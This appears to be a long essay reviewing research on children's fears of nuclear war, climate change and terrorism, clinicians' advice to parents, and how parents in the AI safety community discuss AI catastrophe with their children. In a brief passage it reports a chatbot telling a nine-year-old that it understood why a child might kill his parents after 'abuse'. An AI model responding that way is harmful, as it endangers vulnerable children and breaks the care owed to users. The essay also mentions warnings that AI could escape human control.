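Despite its title, Hickman and colleagues' survey included nobody under 16. They asked people directly how far they were worried "that climate change threatens people and the planet", and whether it made them feel sadness or other listed emotions. Some of these people might never have mentioned the climate if the researchers had asked an open question about the future, as Escalona did. Distress was greater among those who thought governments were failing to act and who felt betrayed. The survey took place at one point in time, so it can't show whether the sense of betrayal led to the distress.

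Cripps, in *Being Good Parents Means Having Hard Conversations*, cites a 2020 survey of 2,000 British children aged 8 to 16 by a children's news programme. Almost three quarters were worried about the state of the planet, and 17% said it had affected their eating or sleeping. Swedish children seemed much calmer in 2009, when 70% said they worried little or not at all about climate change. *Investigating perspectives and emotions on climate change among children and adolescents* contrasts them with the young people in the Galápagos study, 70% of whom expressed fear or worry. The difference could be due to the 13 years between the two studies, the setting, or the Galápagos researchers' use of interviews rather than a questionnaire.

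Later studies have surveyed more teenagers but haven't settled how the fear affects them. *Climate change distress and impairment among adolescents in Germany* surveyed 1,021 Germans aged 12 to 17 and found that many were both distressed and hampered by climate change. A 2026 *Scoping review* of research on young people points out that researchers use terms such as climate anxiety, worry and distress inconsistently, which makes percentages from different studies hard to compare.

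For *Estimating the impacts of climate distress amongst an Australian youth population*, Gordon, Bower and colleagues (2026) asked 323 Australians, about 20 years old on average, how often thinking about climate change made them feel each of 12 emotions, and then tracked their mental health from 2020 to 2021. Greater climate distress was associated with increasing symptoms of depression and stress, and with less drug use. It was not associated with more anxiety, worse sleep or heavier drinking.

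Gordon and colleagues interpret these results as causal estimates, assuming they accounted for everything important that could influence both climate distress and mental health. They acknowledge that nobody can test this assumption, which is a strong one for a year that included the pandemic and followed Australia's worst bushfire season. Also, "depressed", "hopeless" and "stressed" were among the 12 emotions, so the measure of climate distress may partly have reflected general low mood.

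### Three ways of coping

Children who are equally aware of a threat can deal with it quite differently. In *How do children cope with global climate change?*, the psychologist Maria Ojala (2012) surveyed 293 Swedish 12-year-olds and found that their answers fell into three groups.

In **problem-focused coping**, children look for something to do about the threat. They think about what they can do themselves, search for information, or talk with family and friends about how to help.

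Children who use **de-emphasising** play down the threat to themselves or decide not to care. They typically say that people exaggerate the problem, that it doesn't concern people in Sweden, or that "nothing serious will happen during my lifetime".

In **meaning-focused coping**, children accept that the threat is serious but find reasons for hope, trust or purpose. They might tell themselves that more people are taking the problem seriously, that scientists will solve it, or that they have to have hope even though the problem is big.

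Children who used problem-focused coping behaved in more environmentally friendly ways and were more likely to think that their actions mattered. But they also felt somewhat worse in general, with more sadness, fear and worry during the previous week. Children who de-emphasised climate change felt slightly better but did less. Only meaning-focused coping was associated with both greater engagement and greater well-being, including more satisfaction with life.

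These relationships were mostly weak. The correlation between problem-focused coping and negative feelings was 0.19, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It almost disappeared once Ojala accounted for how much the children worried about climate change. Looking for solutions may have made them worry more, which then lowered their mood. But as Ojala says, the result would make just as much sense if children who were already anxious worried more about the climate and therefore looked harder for solutions.

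Her most useful finding for parents is that children who concentrated more on solving the problem felt clearly worse if they did little meaning-focused coping, but there was no reliable difference among those who did a lot of it. Optimism about the climate seemed to protect children in the same way. Still, children with a cheerful temperament or an easy life may find hope more readily and also feel better, so teaching a gloomy child to think hopeful thoughts might not have the same effect. Ojala (2013), in *Coping with Climate Change among Adolescents*, found the same three kinds of coping in 321 Swedish teenagers.

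Ojala and Bengtsson (2019), in *Young People's Coping Strategies Concerning Climate Change*, asked 705 older teenagers how they coped with climate change and how their mothers, fathers and friends talked with them about problems in society. They found two styles of communication, one supportive and focused on solutions, the other dismissive and full of doom and gloom. Dismissal and gloom belong together because a parent who says that everything is going to ruin and a parent who says there is no point in discussing it both leave a teenager with little to talk about.

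Teenagers who described the supportive style used more problem-focused and meaning-focused coping, while those who described the dismissive, gloomy style used more de-emphasising. How fathers talked was particularly important in explaining problem-focused coping and de-emphasising. Similarly, young people who play down climate change tend to think that parents and teachers don't take their negative emotions seriously, according to an article for Tufts University on teaching about the climate.

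Ojala and Bengtsson questioned only the teenagers, though, and asked all their questions at the same time. A father may make dismissive remarks because he has given up trying to interest a teenager who doesn't care about climate change. A hopeful teenager may also remember the same conversation as more supportive than a gloomy sibling does. The study does show that frightening and dismissive talk tend to occur together, and that teenagers who report them are more likely to have turned away from the subject than to have faced it.

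### Does taking action help?

Many adults advise frightened children to do something about what frightens them. The American psychologist Susan Clayton, whom Cripps quotes, expects children's mental health to benefit when parents encourage them to get involved. Cripps gives the example of her elder daughter, who announced at five that when she and a friend grew up, they would build a machine to take all the plastic out of the ocean. The idea excited her.

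The longest study on this point, *Adolescent political activism and long-term happiness* (Boehnke and Wong, 2011), followed young people in Germany for 21 years from 1985, when they were about 14. Those who thought nuclear war likely but stayed out of the peace movement had worse mental health in their mid-thirties than those who had been active in it. Boehnke and Wong conclude that doing nothing about a threat one takes seriously is a long-term risk to mental health. But the teenagers chose whether to join the movement, and those who did already worried less about themselves at 14, so they may have been more resilient from the start.

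Shorter studies have had mixed results. The University of Michigan's *Matthew Diemer* describes a survey of 663 Berlin students, with an average age of 13, in which those who understood more about inequality and did more about it were happier a year later. ScienceBlog reports on American research in which teenagers who volunteered or voted had fewer symptoms of depression later. Activists in the same study went on to get more education and earn more, but they also took more risks with their health six years later. Ballard, one of the researchers, couldn't say why, but suggested that activism can frustrate teenagers who are impatient with slow social change.

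Ojala's study of 12-year-olds is another reason for caution, and so are some of the nuclear surveys. Finnish teenagers who were confident they could help prevent war were more anxious about it than those who saw no possibility of change. In Toronto, students who felt fear every day were more likely than others to think they could influence politics, and the students who expressed the most helplessness were among those who said they had no fear at all. Children who believe they can help may therefore also feel some anxiety, which isn't necessarily a bad sign.

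Another objection, on principle, is that adults made the problem and shouldn't hand it to a child. The Child and Family Blog, in an article about Ojala's work, warns that problem-focused coping can place the burden on the individual child. A 12-year-old can cycle to school every day and the climate will still go on warming. If she believes the outcome depends on her, she may conclude that she has failed. Ojala's meaning-focused coping includes trust in people and groups with more power, such as scientists, politicians and environmental organisations, partly so that a child can care about the problem without being responsible for solving it.

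Beardslee had a modest idea of action that avoids most of this difficulty. He thought action could be very beneficial to young people who felt helpless about nuclear war, but by action he meant learning about it, talking with others and coming to terms with it inwardly. No one needs to win anything for that to succeed. (Whether schools and parents should introduce children to the bomb at all was a separate quarrel.)

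### What carries over to AI

People who worry about AI have already borrowed from climate research, not always carefully. On the EA Forum, a user called adekcz warned effective altruists, many of whom work on preventing AI catastrophe, that they could easily traumatise their own children with apocalyptic stories. The post quotes a passage saying that chronic stress, including climate-related stress, can harm a developing brain, but adekcz admits to having spent no time on the subject. None of the studies above shows that hearing about a possible catastrophe injures a child's brain, though the warning may still be worth heeding. The Finnish results concern frequent fear in teenagers, and even there the cause is uncertain.

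The nuclear studies are in one way a closer match for AI than the climate studies. Beardslee described nuclear war as abstract, overwhelming in scale, and outside young people's own experience, so they had to use their imagination to think about it. The same is true of AI catastrophe. By contrast, many of the young Australians in Gordon's study had recently lived through fires or floods, which may have caused some of their distress. Unlike AI catastrophe, however, nuclear war had precedents in Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

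A child's calm about AI is harder to interpret than calm about nuclear war or climate change, because some experts doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe at all, although experts argued about nuclear war too, including over what a large one would do. Ojala's questionnaire classifies a child who thinks people exaggerate climate change as de-emphasising it. A 15-year-old who thinks people exaggerate the danger from AI might be doing the same, or might have read Yann LeCun and found him convincing. In the 1980s, Coles criticised colleagues who assumed that anyone unafraid of the bomb must be in denial. A parent who is very worried about AI could easily make the same mistake.

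The short time horizon is perhaps the biggest difference with AI. Diamond and Bachman's *High school seniors and the nuclear threat 1975-1984* found that as awareness of the threat grew, American seniors tended to decide that nuclear war wasn't imminent rather than become fatalistic. Some of the 12-year-olds in Ojala's research cope with climate change in a similar way, by thinking "Nothing serious will happen during my lifetime." A child who has heard that the chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years is more than 10%, and believes it, can't use that defence. Nobody has studied how children cope without it when the threat is as abstract as this one.

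Parents can use the history of nuclear fear to show children that a widely expected catastrophe may not happen. More than half of the Californian students Goldenring and Doctor surveyed expected a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union in their lifetimes, but the Soviet Union ended without one. This doesn't prove that the danger was small, and it isn't evidence about how dangerous AI is.

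Finally, a child can do less about AI than about the climate. A child worried about the climate can cycle to school, but giving up chatbots would have no noticeable effect on whether anyone builds superintelligence. Problem-focused coping would therefore mostly mean learning and talking about AI, as Beardslee recommended for nuclear war, though an older teenager could also write to a politician. If Ojala's results apply, children who cope this way would also need some source of hope.

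Some of her examples apply to AI better than others. "I trust scientists to come up with a solution" is harder to say when scientists are building the technology and some of them say there is no plan yet for controlling it. It is easier to say that more and more people have started to take the problem seriously. After September 2026, a parent can truthfully say this and mention the employees who asked their government to help slow AI development, even to a child who has already read the frightening posts.

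## What do child psychologists advise?

Researchers who studied nuclear and climate fears mostly measured how worried young people were, while clinicians had to tell parents what to say on the evening after a bombing or a school shooting. The clinicians' advice has become fairly standard. They tell parents to choose a calm moment, ask what the child has heard, correct mistakes, answer briefly and truthfully, name the feeling, say who is working on the problem, limit the news, keep to the usual routines and come back to the subject later. Most of this advice is sensible, but researchers have tested only parts of it, and clinicians developed it for events that differ from AI catastrophe in important ways.

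### The reasons for each step

The REACH Institute's *Overcoming anxiety about the news* gives typical advice. The institute, which trains American clinicians in children's mental health, published it the day after the 2022 school shooting in Uvalde, Texas. The piece draws on an interview with Ruth Stein, a paediatrician in New York.

Stein first advises adults to check whether they are anxious themselves, because they can pass the anxiety on to children. This is the main reason to wait for a calm moment. A parent who has just read that everyone may die within ten years is in a poor state to discuss it and can wait until after dinner.

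The first step, before explaining anything, is to ask what the child has heard, because the child may be afraid of something the parent hasn't thought of. Bernard and McNall suggest the question "What have you heard, and what part is bothering you?" They think the child's real fear is often smaller and more specific than the news. UMass Amherst describes research by Scharrer on teenagers' reactions to coverage of the Uvalde shooting. Some were most upset by how young the victims were, some by the thought that it could happen at their own school, and others by how long the police took to intervene, so the same explanation would not have helped all of them.

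Many children hide their worries to avoid upsetting their parents, according to Stein, and some who seem very anxious say they don't know why. In that case she offers an example, such as "Some kids worry that there could be a mass shooting at their school," and often sees relief on the child's face. This technique is riskier with AI. Most American schoolchildren already know about school shootings, but a trusted adult who used AI as the example could be the first to tell a child that it might kill everyone.

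Once parents know what a child believes, they can correct any misunderstandings. Domestic Preparedness gives the example of a primary-school child who sees a tornado in another state on television and fears it is coming to her house. A child who has heard about AI might think that the voice assistant in the kitchen is the AI that wants to kill people, or that scientists have set a date for the catastrophe.

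Clinicians advise age-appropriate honesty, which means telling children only true things, in an amount and form they can understand and use. Answers to young children should be brief because they can use only a little information, and a long explanation may give them new things to fear. Children who catch a parent in a comforting lie also have less reason to believe the next answer.

Naming the feeling helps when children worry about their own worry, which adults easily miss. Stein says children often do this because they think worrying means something is wrong with them. Hearing that other children feel the same way removes at least that part of the worry. Bernard and McNall go further and claim that naming a feeling calms a child's nervous system faster than reassurance alone, but they cite no study.

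Child psychologists also advise parents to say who is working on the problem, so that the child doesn't feel responsible for solving it. For younger children, the most important helpers may be people they know. Stein finds that schoolchildren who worry about their parents often want to know who would take care of them if something happened, and feel better when they hear there is a plan.

Regular mealtimes, bedtimes and school days protect a child's sleep and show that ordinary life is continuing. Parents can keep the first answer short if they return to the subject later, which also gives the child a chance to ask about whatever didn't make sense.

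Some children need more help than a conversation at home can give. The REACH Institute gives reluctance to go to school and increased aggression as examples of anxiety that interferes with normal life. Parents can't count on somebody else noticing. The University of Kansas' *Ten Things You Should Know About Children Coping with Terrorism* (2021) cites surveys of Manhattan public schools six months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, in which a quarter of children and teenagers had psychiatric symptoms but only a third of those who needed help had received it.

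### Limiting the news

Limiting news has more research behind it than most of the other steps. One reason applies mainly to young children, who may not understand that television repeats footage. A preschooler who sees the same burning building ten times may think ten buildings are on fire.

Frightening coverage can also affect older children who live far from the event. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, graphic reports continued for several weeks and returned with the criminal trial. Some middle-school children who lived 100 miles away had symptoms that affected them at school or at home for as long as two years, according to research described by the University of Kansas. *Media Coverage and Children's Reactions to Disaster* (Pfefferbaum, Jeon-Slaughter and colleagues, 2008) found that children's reactions to coverage of the bombing generally faded over three years. Reactions that persisted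 were related to how much coverage the child had seen right after the attack. About a quarter of the children recalled that the bombing had made them feel "a lot" less safe at home, at school or in their neighbourhood, and for about 10% this feeling persisted.

*Media exposure predicts children's reactions to crime and terrorism* (Becker-Blease, Finkelhor and Turner, 2008) found that children who saw more coverage of the September 11 attacks, shootings and kidnappings worried more and changed their activities more. Signs of stress were more common among those aged 10 to 13, and among children who were poor, belonged to a minority or had already experienced adversity. Girls aged 10 to 17 reacted more strongly to the kidnappings, perhaps because they resembled the victims. The paper favoured moderating exposure for older children as well as younger ones.

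None of this proves that the coverage caused the distress. Anxious children may seek out more news, and families who feel personally threatened by an event probably leave the television on longer. Still, turning off the television has little downside, so parents don't need strong evidence to try it.

The advice may extend to the parents' own viewing. In *Disaster at a Distance*, Kennedy, Charlesworth and Chen found that mothers who watched more coverage of the September 11 attacks felt more anxious, even far from the attacks. The researchers suggested limiting viewing for both mothers and children. However, the diary study *Media News Engagement and Parent–Child Well-being during Regional Conflict* (2026) describes the indirect effect of parents' news use on their children as not yet studied.

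News about AI catastrophe is harder to avoid than footage of a disaster, because a child is more likely to come across it in a post, a classmate's remark or a chatbot's answer than on the evening news. The REACH Institute advises families to limit exposure, especially after an incident that is replayed in an endless loop. That makes sense when the coverage ends after a week or two, but the debate about AI has no such end. Families would therefore do better with a habit they can keep up for years, whatever is in the news, and the institute's advice to keep screens out of the bedroom is a good candidate.

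### A trial with terrorism news

*Children and Terrorism-Related News* (Comer, Furr and colleagues, 2008) reports the trial that comes closest to testing the standard advice. The researchers recruited 90 children aged 7 to 13 from the community, along with their mothers, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Mothers in one group learned an approach called Coping and Media Literacy, while mothers in the other discussed the news with their children as they usually would.

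The training covered modelling, media literacy and contingent reinforcement. In modelling, a mother shows her child how to cope by reacting calmly herself. Media literacy is an understanding of how news works, including that broadcasters cover rare and frightening events far more than ordinary ones. Contingent reinforcement generally means responding warmly to behaviour one wants to encourage, such as a child's attempt to cope, and responding less to behaviour one wants to discourage.

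All the mothers and children watched a television news clip about the risk of future terrorism and then discussed it. Before the clip, after it and after the discussion, the researchers measured how great each person thought the threat was and how anxious they felt at that moment.

The clip left the children more anxious and made the threat of terrorism seem greater. The researchers measured the same children before and after, so this is better evidence that news frightens children than the disaster surveys offer, but it only covers the short term. The older children's sense of how much terrorism threatened society rose more than the younger children's.

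Children whose mothers had received the training perceived less threat than the other children, both after the clip and after the discussion. The trained mothers also perceived less threat and felt less anxious than the untrained ones. In their summary of the results, Comer and colleagues report lower anxiety only for the mothers, so the training seems to have changed the children's beliefs more clearly than their feelings.

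The two groups of children already differed after the clip, before the discussion that the training was meant to improve. Perhaps the trained mothers reacted more calmly while watching, and their children noticed. If so, a mother's expression may have mattered at least as much as what she said afterwards. But the trial tested all three elements together, so it can't show which of them worked.

The trial also compared parents trained to discuss frightening news with parents who discussed it as they normally would. The results support teaching parents how to talk about such news, but no group of parents avoided the subject, so the trial doesn't show whether saying nothing does harm.

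Feeling less threatened is also not always an improvement. A child who thinks terrorists will probably attack her home is almost certainly wrong, so training that makes the threat seem smaller also makes her more accurate. But experts disagree so widely about the probability of an AI catastrophe that nobody can say whether a child who becomes less convinced of the danger is now closer to the truth. If someone repeated the trial with a clip about AI, a better measure would be whether the children slept, played and asked questions as usual.

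Another trial relevant to the advice about feelings tested SPACE (Supportive Parenting for Anxious Childhood Emotions), a treatment for childhood anxiety in which therapists teach parents to combine acceptance of a child's fear with confidence that the child can cope with it. ParentMap's *My Daughter Is Scared of the Future. So Am I* (2026), an advice column in a parenting magazine, reports that the trial was rigorous and that SPACE worked as well as individual cognitive behavioural therapy, a standard talking treatment for anxiety. The result is encouraging, but the trial tested a whole course of treatment, and most children who ask about AI don't need one.

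The table shows what each step mainly rests on.

| Step | Main support |
|---|---|
| Choose a calm moment | Clinical judgement; a parent's calm behaviour was one element of the training that Comer and colleagues tested |
| Ask what the child has heard | Clinical judgement |
| Correct mistakes | Clinical judgement; media literacy, a related skill, was another element of the training |
| Answer briefly and truthfully | Clinical judgement |
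| Name the feeling | Clinical judgement; acceptance of fear is central to SPACE |
| Say who is working on the problem | Clinical judgement; in Ojala's surveys, a style of coping that includes trust in others went with greater well-being |
| Limit the news | Surveys after disasters, and the children's reactions to the clip in the trial |
| Keep routines | Clinical judgement |
| Return to the subject later | Clinical judgement |

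### What they have said about AI

Most professional advice on children and AI concerns products that children use. *Is AI Dangerous for Children?* (2025), a fact sheet from the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry, covers children becoming too attached to chatbots, the collection of personal data, deepfakes, cheating at school and unproven mental health apps. It does not cover extinction or the fear of it. *Are AI chatbots safe for kids*, from the American Academy of Pediatrics, concentrates on similar dangers. In one of its examples, a nine-year-old complained to a chatbot that his parents had cut back his screen time, and the chatbot replied that it understood why a child might kill his parents after "abuse".

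The psychologist Lisa Damour also discussed AI companions in The Ask Lisa Podcast's *AI Companions & Teens* (2025). A clinical psychologist explained in the University of Kansas Health System's *How to protect kids from AI dangers* (2025) that a chatbot can't read a child's body language or make a proper diagnosis.

A psychologist writing about chatbots in ParentMap noted that the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had repeatedly warned that AI could escape human control or threaten humanity's existence. She hoped that "maybe, just maybe, we'll get our act together in time", then set that subject aside to discuss what children were doing with chatbots in their bedrooms.

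This was a reasonable choice, because chatbots have already harmed some children and parents can do something about that now. In a Common Sense Media survey reported by PBS News, about 47% of children aged 9 to 12 said that a parent or guardian had never talked to them about AI safety. But a lesson on chatbot safety doesn't answer a child who wants to know if everyone is going to die, and it could confuse a child who takes "AI safety" to mean preventing that.

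Two pieces from the late summer of 2026 deal with children's fear itself. In a ParentMap advice column published on 27 August, two weeks before Jacob Coxon's resignation, Dr. Laura, who has worked with families for decades, answers a parent whose 12-year-old daughter is worried about climate change, AI and the future. She recommends telling the girl that these things are scary to think about, that uncertainty is hard to live with, and that she can manage it. She suggests that after about twenty minutes, parent and daughter move on to something active, such as taking a walk or writing to a member of Congress. She says the activity doesn't have to match the scale of the problem and can even be a silly game such as Bananagrams, though she has no data on its benefits.

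Bernard and McNall wrote their article in September, after the warnings had spread, and addressed it mainly to schools. It repeats much of the standard advice, which is to ask questions, name the feeling, answer simply and stay open to further conversation. McNall has a certificate in trauma-informed practice, and Bernard is a retired business executive. The newspaper describes neither as a psychologist.

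They suggest telling a child that very clever people share the worry, so "they're slowing down and adding more safety checks right now". This breaks the rule about truthful answers. Employees of the leading AI companies had recently asked their government to help slow development, which suggests that the companies weren't already doing so. The sentence is false reassurance, a comforting statement that the speaker believes is untrue or can't know is true. A parent could instead say that some of the people who build AI are worried and are asking for its development to slow down.

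Therapists quoted in the press that autumn described the fear more than they advised parents. Coleman reports that therapist Mark Wilkes calls it "techistential dread", and that Candice Thompson, the Silicon Valley therapist, had "never seen an existential threat like this" in her career. Both were talking about people in general, so their remarks give parents little help in talking with a child.

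### Where the advisers differ

Stein relies more on reassurance than the others do. She wants adults to assess the actual risk and remind themselves that terrorism, violent crime and accidental death are extremely unlikely. Bernard and McNall warn against telling a child "That's not going to happen", because the child learns not to bring that worry to that adult again. Dr. Laura rejects the same sentence as dismissive.

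Part of this disagreement is about the threats rather than about children. Stein was talking about mass shootings, where an honest assessment of the risk is reassuring for almost any individual child. To give the same advice about AI, she would first have to decide which experts to believe.

Even accurate reassurance may not calm a child. In Scharrer's research on the Uvalde coverage, common ways of coping seemed either to reflect distress or to add to it. She told UMass Amherst that teenagers who have to remind themselves how unlikely a shooting is must already have it on their minds. But the most frightened teenagers may simply have had more need to remind themselves, and a parent telling a child a comforting fact for the first time is different from a teenager repeating one to themselves.

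The advisers also differ on how to handle uncertainty. Stein tries to reduce it with facts about risk, while Dr. Laura mentions it openly and expresses confidence that the child can bear it. Bernard and McNall likewise want schools to give children words for uncertainty instead of pretending it doesn't exist. This openness has a drawback, since many psychologists think that uncertainty itself causes anxiety. But a parent can't remove the uncertainty about AI by staying quiet, and a child with a phone will find out anyway that experts disagree.

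The advice also differs on how long to talk. Bernard and McNall tell adults to say, "let's keep talking about it", but Dr. Laura worries about families who keep talking. She describes a mother whose 12-year-old son came home shaken by a lesson on ocean warming. They talked for an hour, looked things up and were sad together, and the mother thought it was one of the best conversations they had ever had. But the talks became a habit of obsessing about the future, and the next three months were the worst they had ever had.

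Psychologists call it co-rumination when two people go over the same problem repeatedly and dwell on how bad it feels. ParentMap cites research linking co-rumination between mothers and adolescents to more anxiety and depression in the adolescents, but also to closer relationships. That closeness makes co-rumination hard to recognise, because the conversation feels like good parenting. Anxious children may start more of these conversations, so the research doesn't prove that the talking made them worse. Both the mother and the son in the story were already prone to anxiety.

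The two pieces of advice are compatible if parents return to the subject when there is something new to discuss. A child who asks what "superintelligence" means, and a few days later whether anyone is trying to control it, is learning, but probably not if they ask every night whether everyone will die and hear the same answer.

The clearest advice on when to begin is about conversations on using AI. In WBHM's *Why parents need to talk to their teens about AI*, Marc Watkins, a lecturer at the University of Mississippi who researches AI in education, recommends starting when children are in elementary school. It would be a mistake to apply his recommendation to conversations about extinction, because a seven-year-old who can learn not to tell a chatbot her address may be unable to understand what a 10% chance means.

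Dr. Laura's guidance is indirect. She says that around the age of 12, children become better able to think about abstract possibilities, such as the fate of the planet, and to follow one "what if" after another. That makes an honest conversation about AI more useful at that age, but it also makes the child more likely to keep thinking about it afterwards. Stein says younger children mainly need to know who will look after them, while adolescents benefit from an honest discussion of how likely the danger is and what they can do if it comes.

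### Does the advice fit a threat that is still ahead?

Much of the standard advice works because the event is over, far away or unlikely to happen to the child. A parent can say that the gunman is dead, that the tornado was in another state, or that the police are keeping people safe. These reassurances have no good equivalent for AI, because the feared event hasn't happened, it would affect everyone, and people could still be arguing about how likely it is when the child grows up.

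Pointing children to the helpers can make matters worse when the helpers seem to have failed. Several teenagers in the Uvalde research felt fear and anger about the police who were slow to act. Many of the people working on AI safety are employed by the companies building the technology, and a 15-year-old who has read Coxon's post will want to know why they don't just stop.

Some of clinicians' advice already covers ongoing dangers. The REACH Institute mentions the start of the Covid pandemic and discusses children in American communities with many undocumented immigrants, where a workplace raid could lead to a parent's deportation. Rather than telling those families to say that nothing will happen, it advises them to have a plan for who would take care of the child, which helps even when the danger is real. The trial by Comer and colleagues wasn't purely about the past either, since it used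 a clip about possible future terrorism.

But the plan for the deported parent depends on an aunt or a neighbour who will still be there, and nobody can promise that in a catastrophe that kills everyone. Such a plan is still useful for a child whose actual fear is smaller, for example that AI will take a parent's job or that the parent will die. This is one more reason to ask what the child is afraid of before answering.

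Dr. Laura says the subject of a child's fear matters less than what the family does with it. In her experience, a child who stops panicking about rising seas may move on to death, then to AI, then to world politics, and she calls trying to settle each question in turn "whack-a-mole". She would rather teach the child to tolerate any frightening thought. The wording she suggests makes no prediction, so it would be true whether the chance of catastrophe were 1% or 50%.

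That advantage is probably the best reason to think clinical advice can be useful here. But a parent who says "I know you can handle hard thoughts" to a child who asked whether AI will kill everyone has responded to the child's thoughts without answering the question about AI. A seven-year-old may be satisfied with comfort, but a teenager is likely to notice the omission.

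## What do parents in the AI safety community tell their own children?

Most parents in the AI safety community who have written about the subject tell their children little about AI catastrophe. They write more about their own feelings and plans than about conversations with their children. They have had longer to think about the risk than the parents most clinical advice addresses, who have only just become frightened, and some of them consider catastrophe far more likely than most people do.

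There are only a few such accounts, mostly about young children, and we have only the parents' word for what the children thought. Most date from before September 2026, when children were still less likely to hear about the danger from anyone else. Parents whose children took the news badly may prefer not to post about it, so these families may seem calmer than is typical.

### "Not a lot"

Julia Wise, whose daughter looked out for asteroids, gives the fullest account. In *Raising children on the eve of AI* (2024), she doesn't estimate the probability of catastrophe. She mostly pictures her children going to college and getting jobs, "but with better phones". She finds it hard to imagine a future in which AI kills or incapacitates many people, or one in which nobody lacks anything and some people live as computer uploads.

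She compares today's parents to parents in 1750 who raised their children to be blacksmiths or shoemakers shortly before factories arrived. But many groups in history have wrongly believed the world was about to end, and she doesn't want to be a "crackpot" who fails to prepare her children for a fairly normal life.

Wise says she and her husband tell their children "Not a lot." They have occasionally talked with them about the risk from AI, and a bit more about biological risks. The children seem more worried about climate change and pandas losing their habitat, which Wise attributes to hearing more about these outside the family.

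If she is right, what these children had heard elsewhere about pandas affected them more than having a parent who thinks a lot about AI risk, so their worries could also change without their parents saying anything. A child who learned about pandas at school in 2024 could have learned about superintelligence there in the autumn of 2026.

Although Wise told her children "not a lot", she and her husband did ask the older ones directly whether it is fair to have children who may not live long. They said they were glad to be alive even if humans don't last much longer. Wise had been considering the question herself. She thinks a reasonably happy life that ends early is better than no life, and that even five or ten more years would be very worthwhile for her children. A friend's parents asked their priest the same question in the 1980s because of the risk of nuclear war, and he said it was fair.

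This is touching, but it is weak evidence that the children had come to terms with the idea. A child would find it hard to tell her parents that she would rather not have been born, and she may be sparing their feelings, as Ruth Stein found many children do. The children may also have found it easy to accept the end of humanity because they couldn't really imagine it. Still, the family could discuss the question, and Wise doesn't mention anyone being upset by it.

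Her beliefs have had a clearer effect on what the family does. She is trying to be "more grasshopper, less ant", after the fable in which the ant stores food for the winter while the grasshopper enjoys the summer. This means more hugs, more of what the children find fun, and more travel, even when they miss school for it. They still go to school, partly because the pandemic made her doubt they would be happier at home. She is in no hurry to introduce them to AI, because she worries they could get into a strange state of mind or fall in love with it.

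Much of Wise's response is about what to do rather than what to say, probably because a child can enjoy a trip without knowing that her mother thinks life might be short. If the catastrophe never comes, the child will have missed only a few days of school.

### C. S. Lewis and the atomic bomb

Wise also quotes a passage that C. S. Lewis, the author of the Narnia books, wrote in 1948. If an atomic bomb was going to destroy everyone, Lewis wanted people to be "doing sensible and human things" when it came, such as working, listening to music, bathing the children or playing darts, rather than huddling together like frightened sheep and thinking about bombs. A bomb could break people's bodies, he wrote, but so could a microbe, and neither had to dominate their minds.

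The passage appeals to worried parents because it makes an ordinary evening seem worthwhile whatever happens next. But Lewis's advice is for adults; young children already carry on with ordinary life. He offers no help to a parent whose child asks whether the bomb is coming.

Wise finds the passage useful but says it doesn't do justice to trying hard to prevent a future in which everyone is destroyed. Somebody has to think about bombs if there is to be any chance of avoiding them. But parents can work on the problem during the day and put it aside at bath time. Nobody expects a young child to prevent a catastrophe.

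A commenter on her essay raised a different objection, suspecting that many hibakusha (survivors of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki) and their children would have called Lewis's words badly oversimplified or simply wrong. The hibakusha had to go on living after the bombings, whereas Lewis wrote about a bomb that destroys everybody.

The commenter was imagining the survivors' opinion rather than quoting any of them, but the point is good. Lewis's advice and Wise's view of short lives both work best if the end is quick and people are reasonably happy until it comes. Wise acknowledges that she has assumed the worst case is death rather than a dystopia or torture, and that she hasn't properly thought through the alternative. The objection is weaker against the narrower claim that dread makes the time before a catastrophe worse without making anyone safer.

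### Waiting until the child asks

Wise's essay points readers to *AI: Practical advice for the worried* (2023) by Zvi Mowshowitz, a father who writes a newsletter about AI. Mowshowitz takes the danger very seriously and says he won't hide it from his children, just as he wouldn't hide the risk of nuclear war. But he doesn't think it helps to tell children "you may not get to grow up", or to stress it if they already know. He thinks sitting them down for a talk about AI, as parents do about drugs, would only "distress them to no purpose". He wants children to be able to enjoy being children.

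The comparison with drugs explains much of his thinking. A teenager warned about drugs can turn them down at a party, but a child told that superintelligence may kill everyone has no similar way to act on the warning.

One reader wasn't satisfied and asked how and when Mowshowitz would present the information to his children. The reader knew of no concrete policy on this and thought it fairly important for anyone deciding whether to have children.

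Someone without children replied that every child learns about death, and that any child might not grow up. They thought that, to a child, extinction isn't so different from nuclear war or even ordinary war, which many children have had to face. They didn't offer a policy either, but pointed out that telling children that they and everyone they love will die isn't a new problem.

Wise, who also answered, hadn't yet had the conversation because her children hadn't asked. She expected it would make little difference to their quality of life even if she did. Losing someone they knew was a bigger deal to them, while learning about death in general had led to "some bedtime tears" and few other obvious effects. She added that an eight-year-old had apparently already asked her husband about human extinction. If she only found this out afterwards, a parent waiting for the question can miss it even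 when the child has asked it at home.

Neither reply gave the reader an age for the conversation or wording to use. The comparison with death is still helpful because it reminds parents that they have probably had a similar conversation before. But most parents who explain death can add that it almost certainly won't happen for a very long time. Someone who believes that AI could kill everyone within ten years can't honestly say this as confidently, so the child may take the news harder than Wise's experience suggests.

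### Fairy tales and career advice

Another parent who commented on Wise's essay was writing a book for his six-year-old son. His rule was to act as if the family already lived in a utopia, unless that would be too out of place, so he would teach children how to be happy and fulfilled. He would also tell them about the dangers ahead, because parents tell scary fairy tales even in a utopia, and "kids love scary stuff".

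He doesn't describe trying this on his son, so we can't judge it by the boy's reaction. A story has advantages for a six-year-old, who can ask to hear it again or tell the parent to stop. But children enjoy dragons partly because the adult reading the story doesn't believe in them. A boy who learns at twelve that his father believed in this one might wonder whether other stories were true too.

Several parents in the same discussion would rather prepare their children for an unfamiliar future than warn them about catastrophe. One thought it was "definitely not a good idea" to ask a child what they want to be when they grow up. A friend of Wise's similarly said that children shouldn't build their self-image too much around a career, because careers as we know them may well disappear. Wise quotes another parent who had no plan for a daughter's future beyond hoping that she would be happy, healthy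 and eager to learn.

The father with the oldest children had four sons aged 12 to 20. His own job hadn't existed when he was their age, so nobody could have advised him to train for it. His parents had let him spend a lot of time at the computer from about 1988 without knowing whether anything useful would come of it, and he expected his sons to have jobs that don't exist yet either. His comment didn't mention extinction, though his sons were old enough to understand it.

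A parent with almost any p(doom) can truthfully tell a child that the future will be different and that they will have to be flexible. That may be enough for a child who is wondering about jobs, but it doesn't answer one who has asked about dying.

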